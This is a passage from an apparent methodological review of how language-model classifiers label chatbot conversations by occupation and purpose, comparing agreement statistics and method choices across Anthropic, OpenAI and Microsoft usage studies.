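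These figures are about 20 percentage points below the 95.3% that Handa and colleagues reported for the same headings. The comparison isn't exact, because a tool's description may give a reader less information than a whole conversation, and one server can contain tools for different purposes. But the change of question would also lower the figures. Stein used only the top headings because lower-level assignments were less reliable, whereas Anthropic publishes shares for individual task statements.

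### High agreement on rare labels

Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft did a blind check of their own pipeline. The data were too sensitive for outside annotators, so three of the authors labelled 195 English conversations from which software had already removed personal details. They used 95 to improve the prompts and the other 100 for the final test. For each conversation, an annotator saw 20 work activities that might match the user's goal and 20 that might match the AI's action, and marked all that applied. Each set of 20 contained the ten activities closest to GPT-4o's summary and ten chosen at random from the next 90.

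On the 100 test conversations, kappa averaged about 0.51 between pairs of annotators (range 0.41 to 0.58) and about 0.40 between the pipeline and individual annotators (range 0.34 to 0.53). The pipeline had scored about the same on the first 95 conversations, so the researchers hadn't fitted the prompts too closely to those examples.

Raw agreement was well over 90%, which means little for labels this rare. It is more informative to ask how many of one rater's matches the other rater also marked. If both mark the same fraction $p$ of the activities, the shared fraction of their matches is:

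$$s = p + \kappa(1-p)$$

Tomlinson and colleagues say only that the match rate was in single digits. If it was 5%, an annotator would have matched about 43% of the activities that the pipeline matched, even though the two agreed on 94% of all decisions. An annotator would have matched about 53% of the activities that another annotator matched.

The annotators also judged only candidates from the 100 activities closest to each conversation, whereas the pipeline decides on all 332. If the pipeline wrongly matched 0.5% of the other 232, it would add more than one false activity per conversation, when the average on the user's side is about three. The real rate is probably lower, since these activities are the least similar to the conversation, but the test didn't measure it.

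A very common label inflates percentage agreement just as a very rare one does. Stein found that 67% of agent tools were for software development and other IT work, so a classifier that gave every tool that label would be right about two-thirds of the time. The 74% agreement on tools came with a kappa of 0.57, but the 78% agreement on servers came with a kappa of only 0.32. If both server figures describe the same comparison, chance agreement was about 68%. But they may describe different comparisons, because Stein in one place describes the 0.32 as agreement between humans, whereas the 78% is agreement with Claude. If the 0.32 is agreement between humans, the experts agreed only weakly with each other about what the servers were for.

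### Purpose is easier to judge than success

Agreement between classifiers and people depends heavily on what the label describes, and it is high when the label is whether a conversation is about work. Chatterji and colleagues at OpenAI compared their classifiers with human labels on about 150 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. Kappa was reportedly 0.83 for whether a message was work-related.

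Two later studies found almost the same figure. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), whose study is also called *How People Use ChatGPT*, recruited 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan who donated their complete ChatGPT histories. They used a prompt from Anthropic to sort the conversations into work, coursework and personal use. One author then labelled 50 conversations per country without seeing the classifier's answers. They dropped six ambiguous cases, and the classifier agreed with the author on 88% of the remaining 194, with a kappa of 0.82. Counting the six dropped cases as errors would lower agreement only to about 85%. In 15 of the roughly 23 errors, the classifier had labelled a personal conversation as work, often because the user had written in professional language.

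The other study took place at a medical-device company in China that required about 5,000 employees to send its internal chatbot at least 200 queries a month. To find out how many of the queries were filler, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Less Is More*, had a language model sort them into clearly work-related, generic or weakly work-related, and personal or off-task. Three annotators independently labelled 1,000 random queries, using the same information about each employee's job that the model received. Kappa was 0.872 among the annotators and 0.815 between the model and their majority label.

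People agree less when they also have to divide up the non-work uses. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) sorted Microsoft Copilot conversations into schooling, paid work, household tasks, personal care, leisure and unclear. GPT-4o-mini first summarised each user from a set of their conversations, then labelled each conversation using that summary. The two authors labelled 756 conversations without seeing the classifier's labels, and agreed with each other on 69.8% of them (kappa 0.609). The classifier agreed with one author on 73.8% (kappa 0.659) and with the other on 64.8% (kappa 0.546). The effective sample is smaller than 756, because the conversations came from only 58 people and a wrong summary of one person can cause many wrong labels.

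Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also tested a version of OpenAI's division into asking, doing and expressing. The classifier agreed with the annotator on 81% of conversations, but kappa was only 0.55. Most of the disagreement came from "Expressing", which they defined as sharing emotions, statements or reflections. The classifier found 78% of the conversations that the annotator called expressing (recall), but only 35% of the conversations it labelled expressing were correct (precision). They therefore treat the measured share of expressing as an upper bound. They explain that people often disclose something personal before asking for help with it, for example describing a relationship and then asking for advice.

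For this label, kappa ranged from 0.44 in Nigeria to 0.72 in Brazil. With about 50 conversations per country, each figure could be off by 0.2 to 0.3 in either direction, so the classifier may not work better in Brazil than in Nigeria. The check is also too small to rule out that some of the differences between countries come from the classifier.

Judging how well a conversation went is harder still. In OpenAI's check, kappa for interaction quality was reportedly 0.14. Microsoft uses a classifier to estimate whether Copilot completed the user's task. Tomlinson and colleagues report that Hicke and Tomlinson tested it on WildChat, where its kappa was 0.29 with one annotator and 0.12 with the other. The two annotators' kappa with each other was only 0.25.

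Tomlinson and colleagues also had GPT-4o use a six-point scale to rate how much of a work activity Copilot had shown it could help with or perform. Two people's ratings differed by about one point on average. GPT-4o's ratings differed from theirs by 1.06 points for user goals and 1.23 for AI actions, while random ratings would have differed by 1.94.

Such noisy labels can still be useful when aggregated. Across work activities, the estimated completion rate had a correlation above 0.75 with the share of user reactions that were positive. This suggests that the classifier puts activities in roughly the right order, but not that its percentages are right, because a classifier that overstated every completion rate by 20 percentage points would have the same correlation.

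When Anthropic added measures such as task success, AI autonomy and the time a task would take a person, it mainly tested for this kind of ordering, which Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) call "directional accuracy" in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*. For the consumer chatbot, they compared the new classifiers with a researcher's judgement on a small set of transcripts from user feedback. For business use through Anthropic's developer interface, they used internal and synthetic data. They revised or discarded classifiers that performed badly. For task success, a simple question matched human ratings better than a complex one.

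Appel and colleagues concluded that all nine remaining classifiers were directionally accurate, though the classifications might differ somewhat from human ratings. This gives some support to their finding that Claude succeeds more often at managing people's personal lives than at software development. It gives much less support to the success rates themselves, 78% and 61%, and they warn that none of the measures are exact. The measure of purpose has better support because it is the one Roy Chowdhury and Garimella tested on ChatGPT conversations.

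| Study | Items | Who judged | Procedure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handa and colleagues | 150 Claude conversations from user feedback | The research team | Acceptability check | Acceptable: 95.3% (top), 91.3% (middle), 86% (task statement) |
| Tomlinson and colleagues | 100 Copilot test conversations, plus 95 for tuning | Three authors | Blind check of 20 candidate activities per side | Kappa 0.41–0.58 between people, 0.34–0.53 for the pipeline |
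| Chatterji and colleagues | About 150 WildChat conversations | Human annotators | Comparison with human labels | Kappa 0.83 for work-related, 0.14 for interaction quality |
| Hicke and Tomlinson | WildChat conversations | Two annotators | Comparison with human labels for task completion | Kappa 0.25 between people, 0.29 and 0.12 for the classifier |
| Stein | 100 servers and 100 tools for AI agents | 14 outside experts | Blind check of 12 headings | Servers 78%, kappa 0.32; tools 74%, kappa 0.57 |
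| Roy Chowdhury and Garimella | 194 donated ChatGPT conversations | One author | Blind check | Kappa 0.82 for purpose, 0.55 for asking, doing and expressing |
| Daepp and Slaughter | 756 Copilot conversations from 58 users | Two authors | Blind check; the classifier had a summary of each user | Kappa 0.609 between people, 0.659 and 0.546 for the classifier |
| Gong and colleagues | 1,000 random workplace queries | Three annotators | Independent labels, with information about the user's job | Kappa 0.872 between people, 0.815 for the model against the majority |
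| Appel and colleagues | A small set of Claude transcripts from user feedback; internal and synthetic data for business use | A researcher for the feedback transcripts | Comparison with human ratings | "Directionally accurate" |

### Which conversations people could read

Anthropic and OpenAI avoided the privacy problem by using samples that don't represent ordinary traffic. Handa and colleagues at Anthropic used conversations with feedback, which they acknowledge probably differ from the rest but considered more reliable than public datasets. OpenAI's researchers used WildChat, a public dataset. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out that people in WildChat had chosen to use a non-standard interface, which skews the dataset towards technical users. Tomlinson and colleagues had 100,000 Copilot conversations with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but did most of their analysis on other conversations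 because they worried about selection bias.

An unusual sample can misstate a classifier's accuracy because some kinds of conversation are easier to label than others. Suppose a classifier is right about 95% of programming conversations and 70% of all others. Its accuracy would be 85% on a sample that is 60% programming, but 77.5% on traffic that is 30% programming. The sample could instead understate accuracy if people mostly send feedback about long, confused exchanges that are hard to label. Without a breakdown of accuracy by category, no one can adjust the 86% figure to fit Claude's real traffic.

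Other researchers checked their classifiers on conversations from the same source as the ones they were studying. Gong and colleagues drew random queries from the company's logs, and the two Microsoft studies used Copilot conversations with personal details removed. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella drew their test conversations from the donated histories. They recruited their participants through a crowdsourcing site, so their result applies to those people but not necessarily to ChatGPT's users in general.

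Both Microsoft teams used their own authors as annotators. People who wrote the instructions know what they meant by them, and they may resolve doubtful cases the same way without noticing. An economist who reads only the published category names doesn't have that knowledge. Stein's outside experts were closer to the economist's position.

### Can several labels be right?

Researchers often defend low agreement between people by saying that a conversation can have more than one right label. Tomlinson and colleagues found even moderate agreement encouraging for this reason, and note that two annotators in a similar study of ChatGPT data reached a kappa of only 0.27. Daepp and Slaughter also attribute their disagreements to ambiguity rather than systematic error. If they are right, many of a classifier's apparent mistakes are acceptable labels.

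Daepp and Slaughter's results allow a rough test of this defence. Their percentages imply the following breakdown:

| Outcome | Share of the 756 conversations |
|---|---|
| Both authors and the classifier agreed | 56.2% |
| The authors agreed, but the classifier chose another label | 13.6% |
| The authors disagreed, and the classifier sided with one of them | 26.2% |
| All three chose different labels | 4.0% |

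When the authors disagreed, the classifier chose one of their two labels 87% of the time, as would be expected if those conversations were ambiguous between the two labels. But when the authors agreed, the classifier still contradicted them in about one case in five. Ambiguity explains these mismatches less well, because two people had independently chosen the same label.

The Polish job advertisements support the same conclusion. The experts accepted both codes for only 11 of the 59 disputed advertisements they reviewed, so they thought at least one code was wrong in most cases.

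Some disagreements come from missing information. A question about cell division could come from a pupil doing homework or a teacher preparing a lesson, and a reader can't tell from that conversation alone which label is right. Daepp and Slaughter found that their classifier did much better when it had a summary of the user, and that they often needed to read several of a person's conversations before they could label one.

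Gong and colleagues gave both the model and the annotators information about the user's job, and the annotators agreed very well. So low agreement isn't inevitable when people judge what others use AI for. But there were only three simple categories, and one covered just 3% of queries. We can't tell how much of the agreement came from the simple categories and how much from the extra information. The study also doesn't show that people could agree as well on 332 work activities or 19,530 task statements.

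Human agreement can also vary for reasons unrelated to the categories. Before their final test, Daepp and Slaughter labelled 588 other conversations to develop the classifier, and their kappa with each other was 0.852. On the test conversations it was 0.609, although the annotators and categories were the same. The two sets came from different users, and the test conversations may have been harder to interpret. A single kappa from a few dozen users is weak evidence of how ambiguous a set of categories is.

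Where the defence does hold, it creates another problem for a dashboard. Suppose that 30 out of 100 conversations fit only debugging, and another 20 fit both debugging and website maintenance. A classifier could put anywhere from 30 to 50 of them under debugging without giving an unacceptable label. The published share would depend on how the classifier breaks ties, which an acceptability check doesn't measure, and a change of model or prompt could move the share within that range. Microsoft's system reduces this problem by allowing a conversation to match both activities, but it still has to decide how closely a conversation must fit an activity to count as a match.

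### When a classifier agrees with people more than they agree with each other

Researchers often judge a classifier by comparing its agreement with people to the agreement between two people. Tomlinson and colleagues describe their pipeline's kappas as "only slightly lower" than those between annotators. Daepp and Slaughter conclude that their classifier is at least as reliable as a second human coder, because it agreed with one of their two coders more often than the coders agreed with each other.

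A classifier can agree with a person more often than two people agree with each other. Two people can disagree because either one made a mistake, but a person and a perfect classifier disagree only when the person is wrong.

Suppose that every yes-or-no question about an activity has one right answer, and that all raters make their mistakes independently. The correlation between two raters is then the product of each one's correlation with the truth. Kappa is close to this correlation if the raters mark about the same number of matches. Write $r_H$ for a typical person's correlation with the truth and $r_M$ for the model's:

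$$\kappa_{HH} \approx r_H^2, \qquad \kappa_{MH} \approx r_M r_H$$

Microsoft's average kappas of 0.51 between people and 0.40 between the pipeline and a person give an $r_H$ of about 0.71 and an $r_M$ of about 0.56. A perfect classifier would therefore have reached a kappa of about 0.71 with a typical annotator. The pipeline's 0.40 is only 0.11 below the average between people, but about 0.31 below what a perfect classifier would have reached. The calculation doesn't apply to questions that really have two right answers, which is one reason it matters how common those are.

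By the same reasoning, a classifier that agrees with people more than they agree with each other would be closer to the truth than they are. Daepp and Slaughter's classifier only partly met this standard. It agreed with the first author more than the two authors agreed with each other, but with the second author less. In 12.6% of conversations, the first author gave a label that neither the second author nor the classifier chose. The classifier was alone in its choice of label in 17.6% of conversations, and the second author in 21.6%. If the three made their mistakes independently, the classifier is about as good as a second coder.

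Some comparisons also favour the classifier. Daepp and Slaughter report a kappa of 0.743 between the classifier and the "human consensus", but this excludes the 30% of conversations on which the authors disagreed, which are presumably the hardest. It therefore can't be compared with the 0.609 between the authors, which covers all the conversations. Gong and colleagues compared their model with the majority of three annotators. A majority is usually more accurate than one person, so a model as good as a typical annotator should agree with it more than the annotators agree with each other. The model's agreement with the majority (0.815) was lower than the annotators' agreement with each other (0.872), so the model was probably less accurate than a typical annotator, though still good.

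The weakest part of all these comparisons is the assumption that the classifier and the human annotators make mistakes independently. Both Microsoft teams revised their prompts to bring the classifier closer to their own labels, then tested it against labels from the same people. The test conversations were new, but the classifier could still reproduce the annotators' habits, including their mistakes. A high kappa would then show that the classifier labels conversations as its designers do.

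Translation was another possible source of shared mistakes in Daepp and Slaughter's check. GPT-4o-mini labelled the non-English conversations in their original languages, while the authors read English translations by the same model. If the model misinterpreted a sentence, the same error could appear in its translation and lead the authors to agree with the wrong label.

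## What changes when the method changes

Researchers can also test a classifier without human labels by classifying similar conversations twice, changing one part of the method the second time, and comparing the share of conversations in each category. If the shares differ a lot, the published figure depends on that part of the method. Similar shares are harder to interpret, because both methods may make the same mistakes.

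### Labelling clusters instead of conversations

Handa and colleagues published the most detailed test of this kind in an appendix to their 2025 paper. Instead of labelling each conversation directly, as in their main analysis, they used Clio to group conversations in which users had made similar requests. Claude then took each cluster through the same tree of headings and gave the whole cluster a single O\*NET task. They did this with clusters of several sizes and reported the lowest correlations with the direct labels:

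| Level | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad occupational groups | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Occupations | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Task statements | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.18 |

Pearson's correlation compares the sizes of the shares, so a few very common categories can dominate it. Spearman's compares only the rank order of the shares. For task statements, the two classification methods agreed somewhat on which tasks were very common, but hardly at all on the order of the rest.

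Kendall's correlation, τ, measures how consistently the two methods rank pairs of categories in the same order. Ignoring ties, the fraction of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ)/2. This is 91% for the broad groups but only 59% for tasks, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The two samples also differed. The direct labels came from one million conversations between December 16 and 23, 2024, and the clusters came from about 2.8 million between November 28 and December 18. The cluster sample left out conversations that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged as abusive or harmful, but it kept those with no apparent connection to an occupation. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from real differences between the conversations. The broad groups matched closely despite these differences, which makes their agreement more convincing.

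Large clusters also can't reproduce a detailed list of tasks. One of the cluster sizes was about 1,500 conversations, and at that size 2.8 million conversations would form fewer than 1,900 clusters. Since each cluster received one task, more than 17,000 of the 19,530 task statements could not have appeared. Handa and colleagues lowered the correlations further by leaving out every task that neither method had found, on which the methods agreed.

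Even a correlation of 0.95 doesn't show that the shares are right. Suppose a second method moved every group's share halfway towards the average. With 23 groups, computing's share would fall from 37.2% to about 21%, but the correlation would still be 1. Both of Anthropic's methods also used Claude, the same tree and the same O\*NET tasks, so comparing them would not reveal a mistake that Claude makes with both.

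### Why the broad groups agree better

Handa and colleagues attribute the weak task-level results partly to near-duplicate tasks in O\*NET, such as resolving network problems and initial debugging.

Suppose there are 1,000 conversations about crashed servers. Direct labelling puts 700 under the network task and 300 under the debugging task. The cluster method puts 300 under the network task, 650 under the debugging task, and 50 under a writing task outside computing. Switching from direct labelling to the cluster method therefore cuts the network task's count by more than half and more than doubles the debugging task's count, but reduces the total for computing by only 5%.

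In general, if $a_t$ and $b_t$ are the two methods' counts for task $t$, the difference for a group $G$ is:

$$\sum_{t \in G} (b_t - a_t) = \text{conversations moved into } G - \text{conversations moved out of } G$$

When a conversation moves from one task to another in the same group, the group's total doesn't change. But if the two server tasks belong to different occupations, the error remains in the occupation counts. This is why the correlations for occupations fall between those for tasks and those for broad groups.

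Labeling each cluster with a single task makes the confusion between similar tasks worse. If 60% of a cluster fits one task and 40% fits another, the whole cluster is counted under the first. The task shares can then be far off even if Claude picks the best label for every cluster.

The errors cancel only when the confused tasks are in the same group, which depends on where the group boundaries are. In the tree that Claude built, the top heading for information technology accounts for nearly 50% of conversations, while the official SOC group for Computer and Mathematical occupations accounts for 37.2%. Both figures come from the same study and labelling method. They differ because some tasks under Claude's heading belong, at least in part, to occupations outside the SOC's computing group.

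### Accounts, extra labels and the two sides of a conversation

Handa and colleagues worried that counting conversations might give too much weight to programmers, who may open many short ones while debugging. They therefore also counted how many different accounts had used Claude for each task, and found that the occupational groups' shares changed little. But this may not fully remove the effect of heavy users. If they added up the accounts across tasks, someone who used Claude for five different debugging tasks would count five times towards computing. O\*NET's near-duplicate tasks make this more likely, because one person's similar conversations can fall under several of them.

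They also let Claude choose up to three tasks per conversation instead of one, and report "qualitatively similar" results. They give no correlation for this test or for the one with accounts. A conversation's second and third labels will often be closely related to the first, so the results for broad groups may change little. Extra labels would matter more for the shop owner, because they could cover the apology to customers.

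Labelling the user's goal instead of the AI's action makes a much larger difference. Tomlinson and colleagues labelled both in Copilot conversations and found that the two sets of activities had nothing in common in 40% of conversations. In 96%, including that 40%, more activities appeared in only one set than in both. The most common user goals involved learning and communicating, while most of the AI's activity was communicating with the user or explaining things to them. When someone asks how photosynthesis works, the user is learning and the AI is teaching. Both labels are right, but a table of AI actions will show a lot of teaching even if few teachers use the chatbot.

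The number of activities matched to each conversation also depends on the product. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) applied nearly the same procedure to Microsoft's workplace chatbot, M365 Copilot Chat, and found 1.68 activities per conversation on the user's side and 3.26 on the AI's. Both are about half the figures for the consumer version, which may be because workplace requests are narrower. The method divides each conversation equally among its activities, so a typical match carries nearly twice as much weight in the workplace data. An activity's share could therefore differ between the two products even if it appeared in the same percentage of conversations.

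### Another model or another prompt

Stein reports that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed on fewer than 70% of labels at the finer levels of the O\*NET tree. The labels were for AI agents' tools, not conversations. If each tool has only one right label, at least one model is wrong whenever they disagree, so their average error rate is above 15%. It could be much higher if they also make some of the same mistakes. If several labels can be right, both models may be more accurate than this, but the share of tools in each category still depends on which model does the labelling.

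*The Measurement Revolution?* (Dell and Rambachan, 2026) reviews how such choices affect economic research. A researcher measuring something in a set of documents has to choose a model, a prompt and settings, and the definition of what is being measured doesn't determine any of these. In one study the paper cites, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan found that changing the model or the prompt altered the size and statistical significance of estimates from congressional bills and financial headlines, and sometimes reversed their sign. In another, Baumann and colleagues repeated labelling tasks from 21 published studies and found that they could make virtually any hypothesis appear statistically significant with a handful of paraphrased prompts.

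These results concern relationships between variables, which can be less stable than the share of a broad category. Baumann and colleagues also showed what a researcher could achieve by searching for a convenient prompt, rather than how much a typical change of wording matters. But if a company publishes results from only one prompt, readers can't tell how much its figures would change with another.

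Dell and Rambachan consider agreement between several models weaker evidence for a result than it looks. The leading models have similar architectures, are trained on overlapping text, and go through further training that pushes them towards similar answers. They are therefore likely to make some of the same mistakes, and Dell and Rambachan cite research that found such correlated errors on standard benchmarks. For example, two models might both wrongly label a personal conversation as work because its language is formal.

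Another answer is to define a category as whatever a particular model, given a particular prompt, assigns to it. A "computing conversation" would then be one that Claude 3.5 labels as computing when given Anthropic's instructions. Dell and Rambachan object that two studies with different prompts would no longer measure the same thing, and that researchers would have to decide with every new model whether to redo the earlier findings.

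### Rebuilding the index from public data

*The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (Somerstep, Guha and colleagues, 2026) changed almost every part of the method at once. It used 1.67 million English conversations from WildChat, the public collection of ChatGPT conversations. An open-weight model classified 47.2% of them as relevant to an occupation and summarised each of these as a single request. An embedding model found the three O\*NET tasks closest to each summary, and GPT-4o-mini then removed any task that didn't share the summary's core skill or activity.

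The last step removed all three tasks from about 121,000 conversations, or 15% of those that had passed the relevance check. Anthropic's instructions did not include an option to reject every task.

The resulting index shares some broad features with Anthropic's. Computing, business, finance and the arts are overrepresented compared with the US workforce, and legal services have the lowest use of any white-collar field. But the arts rank first, ahead of computing. Only 0.4% of occupations show AI use for at least three-quarters of their tasks, compared with about 4% in Anthropic's study, although Somerstep and colleagues had to adjust the minimum number of conversations for their smaller dataset. They also found more use in protective services, which include police officers and firefighters, because O\*NET lists some translation work there and requests for translation were counted in that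 group.

The embedding program may cause some odd matches. Somerstep and colleagues tested whether texts that embedding programs treat as similar are also close in O\*NET's hierarchy. The correlation was 0.25 for the program they used and 0.20 for the one Anthropic had used to build its tree, so the similarity these programs measure is a poor guide to O\*NET's groups.

The comparison can't show which change put the arts ahead of computing, because WildChat has different users, covers a different period, and includes conversations with models as old as GPT-3.5. The broad similarities are more informative because they appear despite all these changes.

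A fixed list of categories can also hide differences that no change of model would reveal. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella labelled donated ChatGPT histories with OpenAI's 24 topics, then used a clustering program to find topics in each country's conversations without a preset list. The clustering found health questions in India and Brazil, translation between Urdu and English in Pakistan, and religious questions in Nigeria and Pakistan. In OpenAI's scheme, questions about symptoms and religious practice can both count as "Practical Guidance", so two classifiers could agree perfectly on that label without distinguishing these uses.

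### Why Claude's 37.2% and ChatGPT's 4.2% are so far apart

Computing work's share of Claude use is almost nine times the share of ChatGPT use that Chatterji and colleagues found for programming. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists reports from both companies in one table and warns that such reports differ in their populations, products, time windows and taxonomies. The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much some of these differences matter.

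**Taxonomy.** Anthropic's category is broader than OpenAI's programming topic. In the middle level of Claude's tree, software development and website maintenance account for about 14% of conversations, and programming and debugging computer systems for about 11%. Their combined share of about 25% is a fairer comparison with OpenAI's topic than the 37.2% for Anthropic's whole category. The tree puts other computing work, such as system administration and troubleshooting, under separate headings.

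Some of that other work would fall outside programming in OpenAI's scheme. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reprints the instructions for a 24-topic classifier of the same kind. The instructions' examples of "how-to advice" include a question about connecting to wifi, which could easily fall under computer support in O\*NET. Data analysis is also a separate topic from programming.

**Denominator.** After Anthropic's check for relevance to an occupation, 23% of the remaining conversations were not about work. For ChatGPT, non-work messages had reached 73% of the total by June 2025. Imagine removing non-work messages from ChatGPT's total until they also made up 23%. Of every 100 messages, the 27 about work and about eight others would remain. If none of the removed messages were about programming, its share would rise from 4.2% to 12%:

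$$\frac{4.2}{27 / 0.77} \approx 0.12$$

The denominator could explain little more than this, because some programming is for fun and those messages would be removed too. The non-work share was also lower earlier in the study, which would make the adjustment smaller.

**Unit of counting.** Anthropic counted conversations and OpenAI counted messages. Counting conversations instead of messages could lower or raise programming's share. If programming conversations have twice as many messages as others, 12% of messages corresponds to about 6% of conversations. But if programmers tend to open a new conversation for each small problem, as Handa and colleagues thought they might, their conversations could be shorter than average. If they had half as many messages as others, 12% of messages would correspond to 21% of conversations.

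| Adjustment | Claude | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Published figures | 37.2% | 4.2% |
| Count only programming for Claude | about 25% | 4.2% |
| Also make 23% of ChatGPT use non-work | about 25% | up to 12% |
| Also count conversations, if programming ones are twice as long | about 25% | up to 6% |
| Also count conversations, if programming ones are half as long | about 25% | up to 21% |

**Users.** After these adjustments, Claude's share is still at least four times ChatGPT's in one case, but could be only slightly higher in the other. Differences between users are the most obvious explanation for any remaining gap, and other evidence suggests that Claude's users are more technical. Yan and colleagues applied one classifier to messages in publicly shared conversations from five chatbots. "Technical Help" made up 17.0% of Claude messages, the highest of the five, against an average of 12.4%.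 This gap is much smaller than the one between the companies' own figures. But only 946 of the conversations were with Claude, and people choose which conversations to share.

Claude's share also remained high after the one week measured in December 2024. Anthropic put coding at 36% in its September 2025 report, and computer and mathematical tasks made up 35% of conversations in February 2026.

The same company's models can have a very different mix of tasks on another service. *State of AI* (2026) examined OpenRouter, a service through which developers send requests to many companies' models. Programming and technology accounted for more than 80% of Claude's use there. OpenRouter's customers are more technical than the average chatbot user. The study also measured use in *tokens*, the short pieces of text that models process, so a request containing a long program counts far more than a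 short question.

Putting both companies' data into the same categories removes only one of these differences. In *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, Steele and Cruz (2026) compared Claude and ChatGPT on O\*NET's 41 generalized work activities. Working with computers, thinking creatively and documenting information ranked high for both. Getting information and making decisions also ranked very high for ChatGPT, while teaching and advising ranked high for Claude.

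Steele and Cruz treat this as a difference in how people use the two products. But Anthropic instructed its classifier to identify the task the assistant performed, and when a user is getting information, the assistant may be teaching. Some of the difference could therefore come from whether the classifier describes the user's side of the conversation or the assistant's. The denominators also differed. The ChatGPT data covered only work messages, while the Claude data included personal use, and about half of it came from Anthropic's developer interface.

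Stein's comparison of several platforms finds that computing occupations account for nearly the same share of use on ChatGPT (36.6%) and Claude (36.0%), but only 6.5% on Microsoft's Copilot. Stein estimated the ChatGPT figure from a chart, and it is hard to reconcile with the finding that programming makes up 4.2% of ChatGPT messages. Applying Anthropic's broader category and denominator would raise the 4.2% to about 18% at most, if other computing work is as common relative to programming on ChatGPT as it is on Claude. The chart may therefore show something else. Copilot's figure is low partly because Microsoft matches conversations to general activities and then spreads them over all the occupations that perform those activities.

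## Comparisons with surveys, job records and other outside evidence

Human checks and repeat classifications test whether a label fits the text of a conversation. But most people who read a dashboard want to know about things outside the text, such as which workers use AI or how it is changing their jobs. Even a perfectly reliable label could mislead them about these, so researchers have to combine the labels with other evidence, such as job records and surveys.

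### Four meanings of "legal work, 2%"

Suppose a dashboard puts legal work at 2% of conversations. A reader might take this to mean any of four things:

| Meaning | A conversation that would count | What a researcher would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| The text resembles a legal task | A tenant asks whether a clause in a lease is valid | What the conversation is about |
| A lawyer wrote it | A lawyer asks about her own lease | The user's occupation |
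| Someone wrote it for a job | A shop owner drafts a contract with a supplier | Why the user wanted help |
| AI assisted or replaced paid legal work | A company uses a chatbot's draft instead of paying a law firm | What the user did with the answer, and what would have happened without AI |

A transcript is good evidence only that the text resembles a legal task. It often contains clues about whether the user wanted help for work, and classifiers and human reviewers usually agree about this. But the reviewers also had to infer the purpose, so they could make the same mistakes as the classifier. A transcript seldom reveals the user's occupation, and it ends before the user does anything with the answer.

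The percentages for these meanings can differ widely. Suppose that 2% of all conversations resemble legal tasks and are labelled legal. Out of every 100 of these, lawyers wrote 25 for work and five about their private affairs, people in other occupations wrote 35 for work, and tenants, students and others wrote 35 for themselves. Legal conversations written by lawyers would then be 0.6% of all conversations, and those written for any job would be 1.2%. None of these percentages would measure how much paid legal work AI had replaced, because without a chatbot the shop owner might have hired a lawyer, copied an old contract or gone without a contract.

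Sometimes a label mostly reflects the chatbot's habits. Handa and colleagues also had Claude identify which of O*NET's 35 occupational skills the assistant showed in each conversation. Active listening was the second most common skill. They think this is because Claude tends to rephrase what users write and ask clarifying questions, not because users wanted someone to listen.

### What the relevance check lets through

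Anthropic's original pipeline kept every conversation that "possibly" involved an occupational task, so its shares only measure how many conversations resembled such tasks. Handa and colleagues then used a classifier to label the remaining conversations as explicitly work, likely work, possibly work or non-work. It labelled 23% as non-work, so the other 77% include conversations that were only possibly for work.

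The 23% non-work share is an average and probably varies a lot between categories. Handa and colleagues found that most of the non-work conversations still matched an occupational task in a meaningful way. For example, conversations about planning a holiday matched travel agents' tasks. They saw this as a reason for more confidence in the data. It supports using the category shares to study what expertise people seek from AI, but it weakens them as evidence about the occupations themselves. The travel agents' category could consist almost entirely of people planning their own holidays, even though the overall non-work share is only 23%.

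Computing is a large enough category for the limits to be informative. If none of the non-work conversations were about computing, its share of the conversations that were at least possibly for work would be:

$$\frac{37.2}{77} \approx 48\%$$

If all of them were about computing, it would be:

$$\frac{37.2 - 23}{77} \approx 18\%$$

Neither extreme is likely, since some people program for fun and others plan holidays. In either case, computing would be heavily overrepresented compared with its 4% share of American jobs, but the published figure doesn't show by how much.

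The same problem affects the study's findings about pay. Handa and colleagues found that use of Claude peaked among occupations in the top quarter of wages and was much lower for the best-paid and worst-paid occupations. They used the median wages of the occupations matched to the tasks, not the users' own wages, so a student who gets help with programming homework adds to the count for a well-paid occupation. The researchers also warn that they may overestimate some kinds of use because the method ignores how difficult a request is. For example, a question about how to make a basic omelette may be matched to a chef's work even though it doesn't take a chef's expertise.

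### Messages from people whose jobs are known

Chin and Richmond at OpenAI could compare messages with the occupations users entered at sign-up. The users were Americans with ChatGPT Business, but the messages came from their individual accounts. The researchers kept only users who fitted exactly one of eight groups, such as legal, finance or design.

A classifier first matched each message to an intermediate work activity. It then chose a more detailed activity from under that one or the five most similar to it. To decide whether the detailed activity belonged to the sender's occupation, the researchers did the following:

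1. They matched each of the eight groups to detailed SOC occupations, weighted by employment, and used O*NET to list the activities linked to those occupations.
2. They labelled an activity generic if it resembled work linked to most of the groups. They also adjusted some activities by hand, for example by making editing generic.
3. They counted any other activity as within the sender's occupation if it was on the group's list, or if its embedding had a cosine similarity of at least 0.80 to an activity on the list.
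4. They counted the rest as cross-occupation, but excluded activities that belonged to none of the eight groups, such as healthcare.

These rules affect the headline finding that 43.5% of occupation-specific messages concerned another occupation's tasks. A stricter similarity threshold would put more messages outside the sender's occupation. The share also depends on which messages are excluded as generic. If borderline exclusions made up 5% of all messages, counting them as cross-occupation would raise the share from 43.5% to 50%, while counting them as the sender's own work would lower it to 38.5%.

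Some of the cross-occupation tasks look like ordinary parts of the sender's job. For example, O*NET links creating marketing materials most closely to marketing, but the task was most prominent among designers. The study assigns discussing goods or services with customers to customer experience, and this task made up 70.8% of the customer-experience messages that marketers sent.

The results for legal work show how much the first two meanings in the table can differ. Chin and Richmond treat communicating with government agencies as closest to legal work, and it made up 21.4% of the "legal" messages from people in customer experience. A count of legal tasks would therefore include messages from customer-service staff who were writing to a government office. It would also miss much of what legal staff do with ChatGPT, since 56% of their occupation-specific messages concerned other occupations'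 tasks.

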